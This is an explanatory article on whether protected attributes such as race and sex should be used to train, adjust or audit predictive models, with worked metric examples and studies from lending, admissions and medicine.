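# Using Protected Attributes to Reduce Bias in Trained Models, and What Concealing Them Can Settle

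## What are protected attributes, and where can a model use them?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research on whether automated decisions about people put groups defined by race, sex or similar characteristics at a disadvantage. These decisions usually rely on a predictive model, a program that finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. A bank can train a model on old loans to estimate who will repay. Employers use similar models to choose whom to interview, and hospitals use them to decide who should get extra care. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) lists cases in which such models went wrong, including a recruitment model that marked down women applying for programming jobs and a health care tool that directed more resources to white patients than to Black patients with the same level of need.

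To find or reduce a disparity of this kind, someone has to know who belongs to which group. But legal restrictions or caution often keep that information from the people who build the model. The long-running argument about using it starts from this conflict.

A protected attribute, which many papers call a "sensitive attribute", is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. A proxy is a permitted feature that partly reveals a protected attribute. The standard example is postcode, since a lender in a segregated city can infer a good deal about an applicant's race from an address. Other proxies are harder to spot. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, point to the telematics devices of car insurers, which record driving behaviour in such detail that the data may stand in for characteristics the insurer never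 asked about. Several features can also reveal a protected attribute together when none of them does so alone. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these patterns "redundant encodings", and because of these, deleting the race column from a dataset does not remove the information about race. Deleting the proxies as well is rarely practical because, as Kim notes, some of them also bear on the outcome the model has to predict.

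### Four points of use

Take a bank that wants a model for approving loans. Race could enter at four points:

- As an input to the model. The bank supplies each applicant's race along with income and debts, so two applicants who differ only in race can get different answers.
- As a training signal. Developers use race while they build the model, for instance to penalise versions that approve one group far more often than another. If the finished model then does without the race of new applicants, this is train-only use, which some papers call a "disparate learning process".
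- As a ground for adjusting finished outputs. The model itself ignores race, but the bank applies a different cut-off score to each group.
- In an audit. Somebody compares the model's decisions across groups and reports the difference. No applicant's result changes unless the bank acts on the report.

Somebody who opposes "using race" may object to all of these uses or to only one. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) describes financial institutions that cannot ask about race in credit decisions but still have to show that those decisions do not discriminate. Often, their developers build the model without seeing protected attributes, while a compliance team holds the attributes and uses them only to audit it.

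Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach, whose position Kim summarises, would allow more. In their view, developers may use race during training as long as the model has no access to it when it predicts. Kim doubts that the boundary between training and prediction can determine which uses of race to allow. A malicious developer could use race during training to find close proxies for a group, then build a model that excludes the group without taking race as an input. By contrast, a developer who discovers that supervisors rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues, and drops those ratings from the training data, has considered race without sorting any applicant by it.

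People may object on privacy grounds to giving a lender their ethnicity, whatever the lender promises to do with it. Kilbertus and colleagues add that collecting such data widely makes any breach more harmful. These privacy objections also apply to audits, because an ordinary audit needs somebody to hold the data.

### Treatment disparity and impact disparity

The terms "treatment disparity" and "impact disparity" recur in the debate. Both resemble legal terms, but Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, distinguish them from their legal counterparts. A model shows treatment disparity when its decision rule formally depends on the protected attribute, for example by taking race as an input or applying different cut-offs to different groups. Using the attribute only for training or auditing does not create treatment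 disparity. Impact disparity means that outcomes differ between groups, whether or not the rule uses the attribute.

Treatment disparity and impact disparity can each occur without the other. A model that never receives race but relies heavily on postcode may approve white applicants far more often, which is impact disparity without treatment disparity. A bank that sets a different cut-off for each group to equalise approval rates uses treatment disparity to remove the disparity in approvals.

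In US employment law, "disparate treatment" means intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of proxies, so a rule with no treatment disparity can still qualify. "Disparate impact" means unjustified harm from practices that look neutral, so unequal outcomes alone do not establish it. Much of the technical literature uses these legal phrases for the technical properties, so readers have to check which meaning an author intends.

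### Four ways to measure a gap

Impact disparity needs a number, and researchers have proposed many. The four most relevant here all come from a simple count of decisions and outcomes. Suppose the bank's model has decided on 20 applicants, 12 in group 1 and 8 in group 0, and that the true outcome is known for each. (A real bank seldom learns whether somebody it refused would have repaid, which is a practical weakness of every metric below except statistical parity and predictive parity.)

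| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 6 | 3 |
| Would repay, refused | 2 | 1 |
| Would default, approved | 2 | 1 |
| Would default, refused | 2 | 3 |
| All applicants | 12 | 8 |

Ŷ = 1 means the applicant is approved, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and A is the applicant's group. P(… | …) is the share of people meeting the conditions after the bar who have the property before it.

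The statistical parity gap is the rate of favourable decisions in one group minus the rate in the other:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = 8/12 − 4/8 ≈ 0.17

Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still score zero, if it approved the same percentage of each. They also object that the metric counts a perfect model as unfair when groups repay at different rates. In the table, a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 8 of 12 and 4 of 8, and its gap would again be 0.17.

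The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counted only among people whose true label is favourable, here those who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = 6/8 − 3/4 = 0

A creditworthy applicant has a 75% chance of approval in either group. By this measure the model is fair.

Equalized odds asks for more. The approval rate must match among those who would repay (the true positive rate) and also among those who would default (the false positive rate):

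P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for y = 1 and y = 0

The true positive rates are equal, as just computed. The false positive rates are 2/4 = 0.50 in group 1 and 1/4 = 0.25 in group 0, so the model fails. A future defaulter in group 1 is twice as likely to get a loan as one in group 0.

Predictive parity turns the question round and starts from the approvals. Among the people the model approves, the same share should repay in each group:

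P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0)

That share, the positive predictive value, is 6/8 in group 1 and 3/4 in group 0. The condition holds.

The same 20 decisions therefore satisfy equal opportunity and predictive parity but fail statistical parity and equalized odds. Better engineering would not necessarily fix this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that ties the quantities together within any group. With p for the share of the group whose true label is positive, PPV for the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates:

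FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In group 1, p is 2/3, and the formula gives a false positive rate of 2 × 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.50. In group 0, p is 1/2, and it gives 1 × 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25. When the groups have equal positive predictive values and true positive rates but different repayment rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless no defaulter gets a loan.

This conflict became public through COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high risk as white defendants who also did not. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants and found support for both statements. 51% of the black defendants had reoffended, against 39% of the white defendants. Because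 these rates differ, a fallible tool that satisfies predictive parity must have different error rates for the two groups. A demand for a "fair" model therefore needs to specify which metric it means.

When groups are small, a single decision can also change the statistical parity gap substantially. If the bank had approved one more person in group 0, the gap would have dropped from 0.17 to 0.04. Ferrara (2026) therefore argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors should run statistical tests suited to the size of each group instead of comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold.

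All four metrics compare groups, so calculating them requires knowing or guessing each person's group. Individual and counterfactual fairness instead concern how a model treats one person.

### Three families of methods for reducing bias

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on reducing bias and sorts the methods by the stage at which they act. Of these publications, 123 use pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some counted more than once.

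Pre-processing changes the data before training. One common technique, reweighing, gives some records more weight than others so that group and outcome are no longer correlated. If the 20 applicants above were the training data, each repayer would get a weight of 1.2 in group 0 and 0.9 in group 1, and each defaulter would get 0.8 in group 0 and 1.2 in group 1. Both groups would then have a weighted repayment rate of 60%.

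In-processing changes the training objective or adds constraints to it. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) describes the two usual forms. Developers can minimise L(h) + λΩ(h), where L(h) is the prediction error of a model h, Ω(h) measures its unfairness, and λ sets the weight of unfairness relative to error. Or they can minimise L(h) alone while keeping a chosen fairness gap below a fixed tolerance. According to Ferrara, in-processing typically gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness, but its methods fit only particular kinds of model.

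Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a model that has already been trained. If the model gives scores, the bank can set a separate threshold for each group. For a model that gives only yes or no, Hardt and colleagues show how to reach equalized odds by randomizing the final decision, with probabilities that depend on the model's answer and the person's group.

The table shows how the lottery works. If both kinds of error count equally, the best solution leaves every decision in group 1 unchanged. In group 0, the bank approves each person the model approved with probability 0.875, and each person the model refused with probability 0.375. The true positive rate in group 0 stays at 0.75 and the false positive rate rises to 0.50, which matches group 1. Expected errors rise from 6 to 7 in 20, and the extra error is in group 0. This satisfies the metric by making decisions less accurate for the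 group the model already approved less often, which is not what most people mean by fairness.

All three families of methods normally need the protected attribute while developers are building or correcting the model. Developers use it to set the weights, compute the penalty, or estimate the error rates that the lottery has to equalise. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that most methods depend on access to the attribute, though some researchers try to infer it from other features when it is missing.

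The families differ more in whether they need the attribute at decision time. Reweighing and fairness penalties can produce a model that runs on permitted features alone. However, some in-processing methods in the survey by Hort and colleagues train a separate model for each group, so the bank has to know an applicant's group to choose the right model. Group thresholds and the lottery also need the group of each new applicant, so a bank that may not ask applicants for their race cannot set a separate threshold for each race. A few post-processing methods avoid this requirement by editing the model, for example by changing the labels at the ends of a decision tree's branches, and need the attribute only during the correction. For methods that need it at every decision, *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, warns that obtaining sensitive information for every prediction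 is often infeasible.

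## Why would anyone use protected attributes in training?

The most basic reason is that correcting a bias requires measuring it, and that means knowing which groups people belong to. *Race-Aware Algorithms* notes that discarding demographic data makes bias harder to detect and sometimes worse.

Even methods that avoid the attribute have this problem. *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that trains without race. It picks out the records that a simple model predicts with the least confidence, where gaps between groups tend to be smaller, and uses them to adjust the main model. But the researchers still needed people's race to check whether the gaps had shrunk.

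On its own, this supports audits more than training on the attribute. A compliance team could measure the gap without the developers ever seeing the data. The developers would then know the model has a problem but have few ways to fix it, since most correction methods need the attribute.

### Proxies and the postcode example

Another argument for using protected attributes is that deleting them leaves proxies for them in the data. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports that some AI models can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, although people can see no sign of race in the image.

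Protected attributes can be harder to predict from financial records. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict gender from the other features in 30,000 Taiwanese credit records. Given one random woman and one random man, their best model would pick out the woman about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They regard this as proof that ignoring gender does not work. However, 65% is a weak signal, and their credit models passed all three of the standard fairness checks they ran. Whether a proxy harms anyone depends on how the model uses it.

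Suppose a bank has records of 500 past applicants from group A and 500 from group B. Its loan officers approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Postcode P is home to 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the other applicants live in postcode Q. Within each group, the officers approved the same share of applicants in both postcodes. The bank trains a model to predict these past approvals from postcode alone.

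In postcode P, the officers approved 240 of the 400 applicants from group A and 30 of the 100 from group B. The model therefore estimates a 270/500 = 54% chance of approval for anyone in P. In the other postcode, they approved 60 of 100 from group A and 120 of 400 from group B, which gives 180/500 = 36%. If the bank approves everybody with an estimate of at least 50%, it approves all of P and nobody else, which is 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups' approval rates was 30 percentage points under the officers and is 60 under the model, although the model never received anyone's group. The gap doubles because the cut-off turns a moderate difference between the two estimates into approval for everyone in one postcode and rejection for everyone in the other.

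Now the bank adds group as an ordinary input. The estimates become 60% for everyone in group A and 30% for everyone in group B, so the model approves all of A and none of B.

Alternatively, the bank can keep group out of the inputs and use it to impose a parity constraint, which requires the model to approve both groups at the same rate. Let q₁ be the share of applicants it approves in postcode P and q₂ the share in the other postcode. The gap between the groups is then

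(0.8q₁ + 0.2q₂) − (0.2q₁ + 0.8q₂) = 0.6(q₁ − q₂)

This is zero only if both postcodes have the same approval rate. If the bank wants to make 500 loans, as before, it has to approve half the applicants in each postcode. The model has no other information about them, so the bank would have to choose that half at random.

| Decision rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
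| Loan officers | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Model with postcode only | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Model with postcode and group as inputs | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Model with postcode only, under a parity constraint | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last two models both use the protected attribute, but one has the largest gap in the table and the other has none. A general argument for or against using the attribute is therefore hard to assess without knowing how the model uses it.

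### How a fairness penalty enters training

Drawing lots is a poor way to lend money, and the bank only has to do it here because the model has a single feature. Suppose the bank also records whether applicants have savings. Half of the people in each group and postcode do, and the officers approved savers more often: 70% against 50% in group A, and 40% against 20% in group B. A model that sees postcode and savings, but not group, makes these estimates:

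| | Savings | No savings |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode P | 64% | 44% |
| Other postcode | 46% | 26% |

With the 50% cut-off, it approves only the savers in P, who make up 40% of group A and 10% of group B.

A developer can reduce this gap by in-processing, that is, by changing the training objective. Write h(x) for the model's estimate for an applicant with features x, y for the officers' decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and n for the number of records. A common measure of error is

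L(h) = (1/n) Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Nobody's group appears in this formula. The developer now adds a second quantity, the gap between the groups' average estimates:

G(h) = average of h(x) in group A − average of h(x) in group B

The program then minimises the two together:

J(h) = L(h) + λG(h)²

The second term is the fairness regulariser, or penalty, and λ is its weight. Because G is squared, a gap in either direction raises the total. In each round of training, the program computes estimates for the applicants, calculates L, sorts the estimates by group to calculate G, and adjusts the model to lower the total. The program needs the group labels only to calculate G, and the finished model uses only postcode and savings.

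The penalty uses estimates instead of final decisions because a small adjustment to the model usually changes no decisions. If it used decisions, the program could not determine which direction of adjustment was better.

In the example, the ordinary model's estimates (λ = 0) average 50.4% for group A and 39.6% for group B. With λ = 1, the total is lowest when both estimates for postcode P fall by 5.3 points and both for the other postcode rise by the same amount. Savers outside P now get 51.3%, just above the cut-off. The bank approves every saver and no one else, and savers make up half of each group. The gap in approvals drops from 30 points to zero, although the average estimates still differ by 4.4 points.

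A weaker penalty might not change any decisions. With λ = 0.5, savers outside P get 49.8%, and the bank makes the same decisions as before. Developers therefore have to check the gap in decisions as well as the penalty.

The penalty also increases the number of applicants, out of 1,000, for whom the model's decision differs from the officers', from 380 with the ordinary model to 400. People often cite this loss of accuracy against fairness methods, but accuracy here means agreement with past decisions. If the officers were prejudiced, some of the disagreement is an improvement.

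The constraint form drops λ and limits the gap instead:

minimise L(h) subject to |G(h)| ≤ α

In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues express many fairness metrics as the difference between two groups in the average of some quantity, among people who meet some condition. The statistical parity and equal opportunity gaps both fit this form, while equalized odds needs limits on two such gaps, one for each true outcome.

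They also developed a version for organisations that know the group of only a few people. It uses estimated probabilities of group membership for everyone else, based for instance on surnames and addresses, and limits an upper bound on the true gap. In their tests, it reduced accuracy by up to 5 percentage points less than other methods with limited access to the attribute, for the same limit on unfairness.

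Some supporters of using the attribute would keep it out of the training objective. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should change how an institution uses its predictions but not the predictions themselves. On this view, a bank should give the model each applicant's group, get the most accurate estimates it can, and then choose a threshold for each group.

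In the example, those estimates would be 70% and 50% in group A and 40% and 20% in group B. With a threshold of 60% for A and 30% for B, the bank would approve all the savers, as it did with the penalty. But group thresholds create treatment disparity and require the bank to know every applicant's group. A penalty avoids both problems, though using groups only in training has its own drawbacks.

### When the same feature means different things

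Adding group membership as an ordinary input badly hurt group B. In other cases it helps the disadvantaged group, because the same feature can have a different relationship to the outcome in each group.

If a firm's managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest rating, a model that does not know anyone's gender will learn that low ratings go with poor performance and will apply this to women too. With gender as an input, it can learn that the ratings predict performance only for men.

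Reid and O'Callaghan give a less extreme example in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, using simulated hiring data. Women made up about a third of the applicants, and suitable women often had less experience than suitable men. When the model was given both experience and gender, 27% of the people it selected were women. Without gender, that fell to 17%, and the model's accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. The model with gender had compensated for the difference in experience by marking men down slightly. Reid and O'Callaghan built this pattern into their data, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common.

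Adding the protected attribute hurt group B but helped these women because the blind model (the one without the attribute) was wrong in opposite directions. In postcode P, the blind model gave members of group B a 54% chance of approval, although the officers had approved only 30% of them, so adding group membership lowered the estimate. In the hiring data, the blind model's estimates for women with little experience were too low, so adding gender raised them.

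A model is calibrated for a group if its estimates match the group's actual outcomes, so that about 20 in 100 members with an estimated default risk of 20% do default. Training with the protected attribute usually improves calibration, but this benefits a group only if the errors of the model trained without it disadvantaged that group.

### Evidence from admissions and lending

Two older studies did a lot to establish the case for using protected attributes, though their models are now outdated. In the first, a study of college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues trained models to predict who would get low grades at college. They used records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students from a national sample of Americans who were in eighth grade in 1988. A simulated college then ranked Black and white applicants separately and decided how far down each list to admit.

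If the college was willing to have 14% of its students finish with a grade average below 2.75, the blind model let it admit a class that was 7% Black. The model with race as an input raised this to 19%, with the same share of students below 2.75. School results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, so the blind model had ranked many of the Black applicants in the wrong order.

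This finding may not generalize. *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025), a report from the testing company ACT, concludes that leaving race out of such models introduces no notable bias and may even make them fairer. ACT has a commercial interest in models that use its scores. Still, the 1988 sample had no ACT or SAT scores, so both results may be right for their own data.

*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) looks at individual applicants instead of group shares. It retrained its ranking models on random resamples of the same data, and at most 9% of applicants consistently ranked in the top 20%. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants.

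The other older study, *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022), used public data from a global fintech lender to simulate three legal regimes. The first let the lender use gender in its models, the second let it collect gender but not use it as a feature, and the third barred both. Prohibiting the use of gender substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit.

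In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, one of the researchers reports that when the model left out gender, discrimination, measured by positive predictive values, rose nearly 2.8 times and profit fell by about 0.25%. According to the article, women were better borrowers than men with the same work experience, but most past borrowers were men, so a model without gender scored everyone by the male pattern.

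The researchers also predicted each applicant's gender from the other features, with up to 91% accuracy. Giving these predictions to the model cut discrimination by almost 70%. The blind model already had the features used to make the predictions, but it had not used them to make the same correction. This complicates the argument from proxies, because a model can lack the benefit of knowing an attribute even when its other features are enough to predict it accurately.

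*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American fintech platform. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women were charged too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, less than the 8.3% to 8.8% for other racial groups, so their terms were relatively generous.

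To find out why, the researchers trained two risk models on the platform's own features, since the platform would not share its actual risk score. The blind model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The other model, which also used estimates of each borrower's race and gender, was calibrated for every group. Using it would raise approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by 3 points for Black borrowers, whose average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points.

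So the same correction would help one disadvantaged group and hurt another. It would hardly affect how well the lender tells good risks from bad overall. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the blind model scored 0.665 and the model using both attributes scored 0.667. Somebody who wants prices to match risk has a good reason to use both attributes here. But if the aim is more credit for Black borrowers, using race as a plain input makes things worse, and the lender would need something like a parity constraint instead.

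### Race in clinical risk models

A high estimate of risk usually costs a borrower money, but it can bring a patient more screening or earlier treatment. So in medicine, the danger for a disadvantaged group is often that a model underestimates the group's risk.

At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*. Since 2019, medical societies have removed it from several of them, including those for lung function, kidney function and cardiovascular risk. One reason was that the race coefficient in the old kidney equations artificially raised the results of people of African descent (Mensah, 2026, *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*).

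But removal can also hurt the patients it is supposed to protect. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* tests a model that doctors use to decide how often to screen women and whether to offer extra imaging. The original model includes race and ethnicity, and for Black women it predicted about as many advanced cancers as occurred. Without race and ethnicity, it predicted only 61 for every 100 that occurred. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share rated intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5%.

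For Asian women, the model without race overestimated risk by 28%. It flagged 16.7% of those who developed advanced cancer, compared with 6.1% for the model with race, but overestimating risk also means extra screening for women who do not need it.

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) cites losses of this kind to defend using race as a predictor. It points out that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up in their own predictions to reduce racial disparities. The breast cancer results make this question pressing because the same women bear both the loss of accuracy and the disparity.

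In other cases, removing a protected attribute changes predictions less. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports that 35.9% of Black patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, compared with 20.7% of white patients. Yet removing race from the model would lower the estimate for a typical Black patient by only about 3 percentage points, because the other predictors capture most of the difference.

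A better estimate also helps a patient only if it changes a decision. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions with and without race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024) reports that the benefit of including race was smaller than expected, partly because most people would get the same care either way. The benefit may be larger when doctors have to ration care. The study also assumed that the race-aware estimates were accurate, which favors race-aware models.

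That assumption can fail when a model moves to a new population. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) reports that adding race to a lung function model that included height reduced the average error for Asian people by 48.3% in the UK Biobank, a large health database. In an American health survey, the same adjustment increased that error by 1.8%. Hospitals may be unable to check for this. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) shows that some datasets cannot be used to tell reliably whether a group gains or loses when a model uses personal attributes.

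## Why keep protected attributes out of training?

The case for using protected attributes rests mostly on results, such as smaller gaps between groups or more accurate estimates. Some objections would apply even if every result were good, because they concern what institutions should be allowed to do to people and know about them. Other objections are based on poor results. In several studies, a model served a group worse after developers added the group's attribute.

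### Judging people without regard to group

Many people believe that nobody's loan, job or treatment should depend on their race or sex, even when the aim is to help. For example, a bank whose model uses postcode and savings but not group could help group B by lowering that group's cut-off from 50% to 45% and keeping group A's at 50%. Savers outside postcode P have an estimate of 46%, so the bank would approve those in group B and refuse those in group A, although it knows of no other difference between them. The refused applicants had no part in the loan officers' past decisions, and some may be poorer than the people the bank approved.

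A related complaint is that using group as an input holds people responsible for what strangers did. A lender might lower its estimate of a woman's chance of repaying because other women defaulted. Any prediction from past records does this to some extent. Using postcode, for example, ties people to their neighbours' records. But people cannot change their race as they can their postcode, and governments and employers have long used race and sex to exclude people. They usually claimed good reasons for it, so some people want a flat rule with no exceptions for good intentions.

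A protected attribute can still affect a decision under a flat rule against using it. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a company that hires on interview scores. Suppose the interviewers add one point to every man's score, so that a man with an ability of 6 scores 7. If the company ranks applicants by score without looking at their sex, it hires him over a woman with an ability of 6.5. Subtracting a point from every man's score before ranking would order the applicants by ability, and the company would hire her. This second rule is counterfactually fair, meaning that an applicant would get the same result if their sex were different and everything not caused by sex stayed the same.

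"Without regard to group" can mean that the rule never uses the attribute, or that the attribute makes no difference to the result. When the records are biased, an employer may have to choose between them. Andrus and Villeneuve note in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) that systems built to be "color-blind" have often discriminated as much as the decisions they replaced.

However, the interview example works only if the bias is uniform and known. If only some interviewers favoured men, subtracting a point from every man would penalise men who had not been favoured, which is the kind of group-wide treatment the principle forbids. The company also cannot observe ability directly, so it has to estimate the bias, and people will disagree about the estimate. The objection is strongest when nobody can say how large the bias is.

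The objection is also weaker against a fairness penalty than against separate cut-offs. A model trained with a penalty can produce the same output for everyone with the same permitted features, although someone may still object that developers chose the model for its effect on racial groups.

### Misuse and masked discrimination

A developer who has protected attributes can use them to discriminate and to hide it. Hamman and colleagues give the example of an advert for expensive housing that goes only to high-income White people and low-income Black people. They adapted it from Dutta and colleagues, whose own version is a software job advert shown to men with high coding scores and women with low ones. With 100 people in each combination of race and income, the housing advert reaches these people:

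| | Saw the advert | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| High-income White | 100 | 0 |
| Low-income White | 0 | 100 |
| High-income Black | 0 | 100 |
| Low-income Black | 100 | 0 |

Half of the White people and half of the Black people saw the advert, so the statistical parity gap is 100/200 − 100/200 = 0. But no high-income Black people saw it. The advertiser made the rates equal by showing the advert to Black people who could not afford the housing.

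Dutta and colleagues call this masked disparity. They measure it with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Write Z for race, U for income and Ŷ for whether a person saw the advert. Then

I(Z; Ŷ) = 0, but I(Z; Ŷ | U) = 1 bit

Knowing only that somebody saw the advert doesn't help you guess their race, but if you also know their income, you can work out their race with certainty.

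An auditor can expose the scheme by comparing people with the same income. Among high-income people, everyone in the White group and no one in the Black group saw the advert. If the auditor counts high income as the favourable true label, this difference is the equal opportunity gap, and it equals 1, the largest possible value. But the auditor has to think of comparing people by income, and a real advertiser may hold hundreds of features. Dutta and colleagues also looked for a general measure of disparity that the legitimate needs of a job do not explain. They listed six properties it should have, including the ability to detect masking, and proved that no measure can have all six if it uses only observed data, without a model of what causes what.

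Keeping race from the advertiser would not prevent this. Suppose the advertiser knows only income and postcode, and that at each income level, 80% of White people and 20% of Black people live in postcode P. It shows the advert to high-income people in P and low-income people elsewhere. Then 80% of high-income White people see it, compared with 20% of high-income Black people, and the overall rate is still 50% for each race. The discrimination is less exact, and the advertiser cannot check that the two overall rates match. But an auditor without data on race could not detect it.

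The danger of misuse is a better argument for restricting who holds protected attributes than for having nobody hold them, because a compliance team can use the data to look for masked discrimination while keeping it from people with a motive to exploit it.

### Privacy, breaches and second uses

Any store of protected attributes can leak, and removing names does not fully protect people, because outsiders can sometimes identify them from the remaining details. Andrus and Villeneuve are at least as concerned about what the rightful holders of the data may later do with it.

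One of their examples is PATTERN, a tool that the US government developed in 2019 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and to guide them into suitable programmes. Its developers trained it on demographic data and criminal histories. In March 2020, the Bureau of Prisons was instructed to use it for a different purpose, choosing which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

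Government agencies also increasingly obtain data that companies collected, so for people at risk of deportation or violence, a label in a company's database can be much more dangerous than an unfair loan decision. Refusing to share their data doesn't fully protect them. US immigration authorities bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, and such a model can expose even people who never shared their data.

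Fear of such uses can also make the data worse. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that the company had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it. If the people most at risk of discrimination are the most likely to withhold their details, a fairness audit will have the least data on them.

These are good reasons to collect less data and guard it better, but an organisation that never asks people for their race may still end up with a label for each of them. Andrus and Villeneuve describe three ways to get one. People can state their race themselves, workers can assign it from photographs or text, or software can infer it from details such as surname and postcode. Companies often choose inference because it is cheap and avoids an awkward question, but it is among the worst options for both accuracy and privacy, since people may never learn that the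 label exists and so cannot correct it.

Having no data can harm the same groups. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many state and local health agencies in the US left race out of their records. This largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latinx people were to the virus until the data improved.

Andrus and Villeneuve leave room for organisations to collect demographic data, but they want a clear and limited purpose and later checks on whether people still consent. They also favour data trusts and cooperatives, in which people pool their data and have a say in its use. In their view, encryption and anonymisation can prevent some leaks and misuse but do not give people control over which categories an organisation uses or what it counts as fair.

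### Crude and contested categories

A dataset usually records one racial category per person, but "race" can mean several things. Andrus and Villeneuve distinguish, among others, the race people identify with, the race they tick on a form and the race strangers take them to be, which can differ for the same person. A landlord who rejects applicants because of their race acts on the race he perceives, so an audit based on what applicants ticked may miss some of his discrimination.

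Official categories can also lump very different groups together. A common method of inferring race from surname and address uses the six categories of the US census, one of which covers all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Even a large study may have to simplify further. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset with nine racial categories but analysed only White and Black patients, because many of the other groups were too small. A clinic therefore cannot use the results to judge whether its model is fair to anyone else.

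People may also mistake the categories for causes. If a model predicts that Black defendants will be rearrested more often, a reader may see this as a fact about Black people when it partly reflects where the police make arrests.

The effect of crude categories on an audit is easier to pin down. Suppose a bank's true approval gap between two groups of equal size is 20 percentage points, and its records put a random 10% of each group in the other. Each recorded group is then 90% correct, and the measured gap is

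(0.9 − 0.1) × 20 = 16 points

Merging groups can hide a gap completely. If the bank approves 70% of one Asian group and 40% of another of the same size, the combined rate is 55%. An audit that compares this with a White approval rate of 55% will show no gap.

In both cases, the crude labels hide real unfairness. This supports using finer categories more than it supports using none. For this reason, researchers in health and education have pressed for separate figures on Asian and Pacific Islander groups. But finer categories reveal more about each person and leave fewer people in each group.

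Another reason to keep protected attributes out of training is that any fixed label can be wrong for some people. Andrus and Villeneuve cite scholars who regard queer and trans identities as fluid and would rather study people's experiences of a service than label them more accurately. But training penalties and separate cut-offs for each group require group labels, so a developer who takes this view has to give up most of the methods for correcting a model.

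### When including the attribute worsens errors

The remaining objection is that using the attribute can backfire on the group it was meant to help. Wang and colleagues trained four kinds of model on about 367,000 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the US from 2015 to 2019. One task was to predict premature discontinuation, which mostly means that patients drop out or stop attending. A false positive is a patient whom the model wrongly flags as likely to do so. The false positive rates for logistic regression, the simplest of the four models, were:

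| | White patients | Black patients | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race as an input | 35.5% | 65.1% | 30 |
| Race left out | 38.8% | 55.8% | 17 |
| Training data reweighed by race | 40.7% | 42.1% | 1 |

Leaving race out barely reduced overall accuracy. The AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who drops out above a random patient who does not, fell from 0.656 to 0.655. The other three models showed the same pattern.

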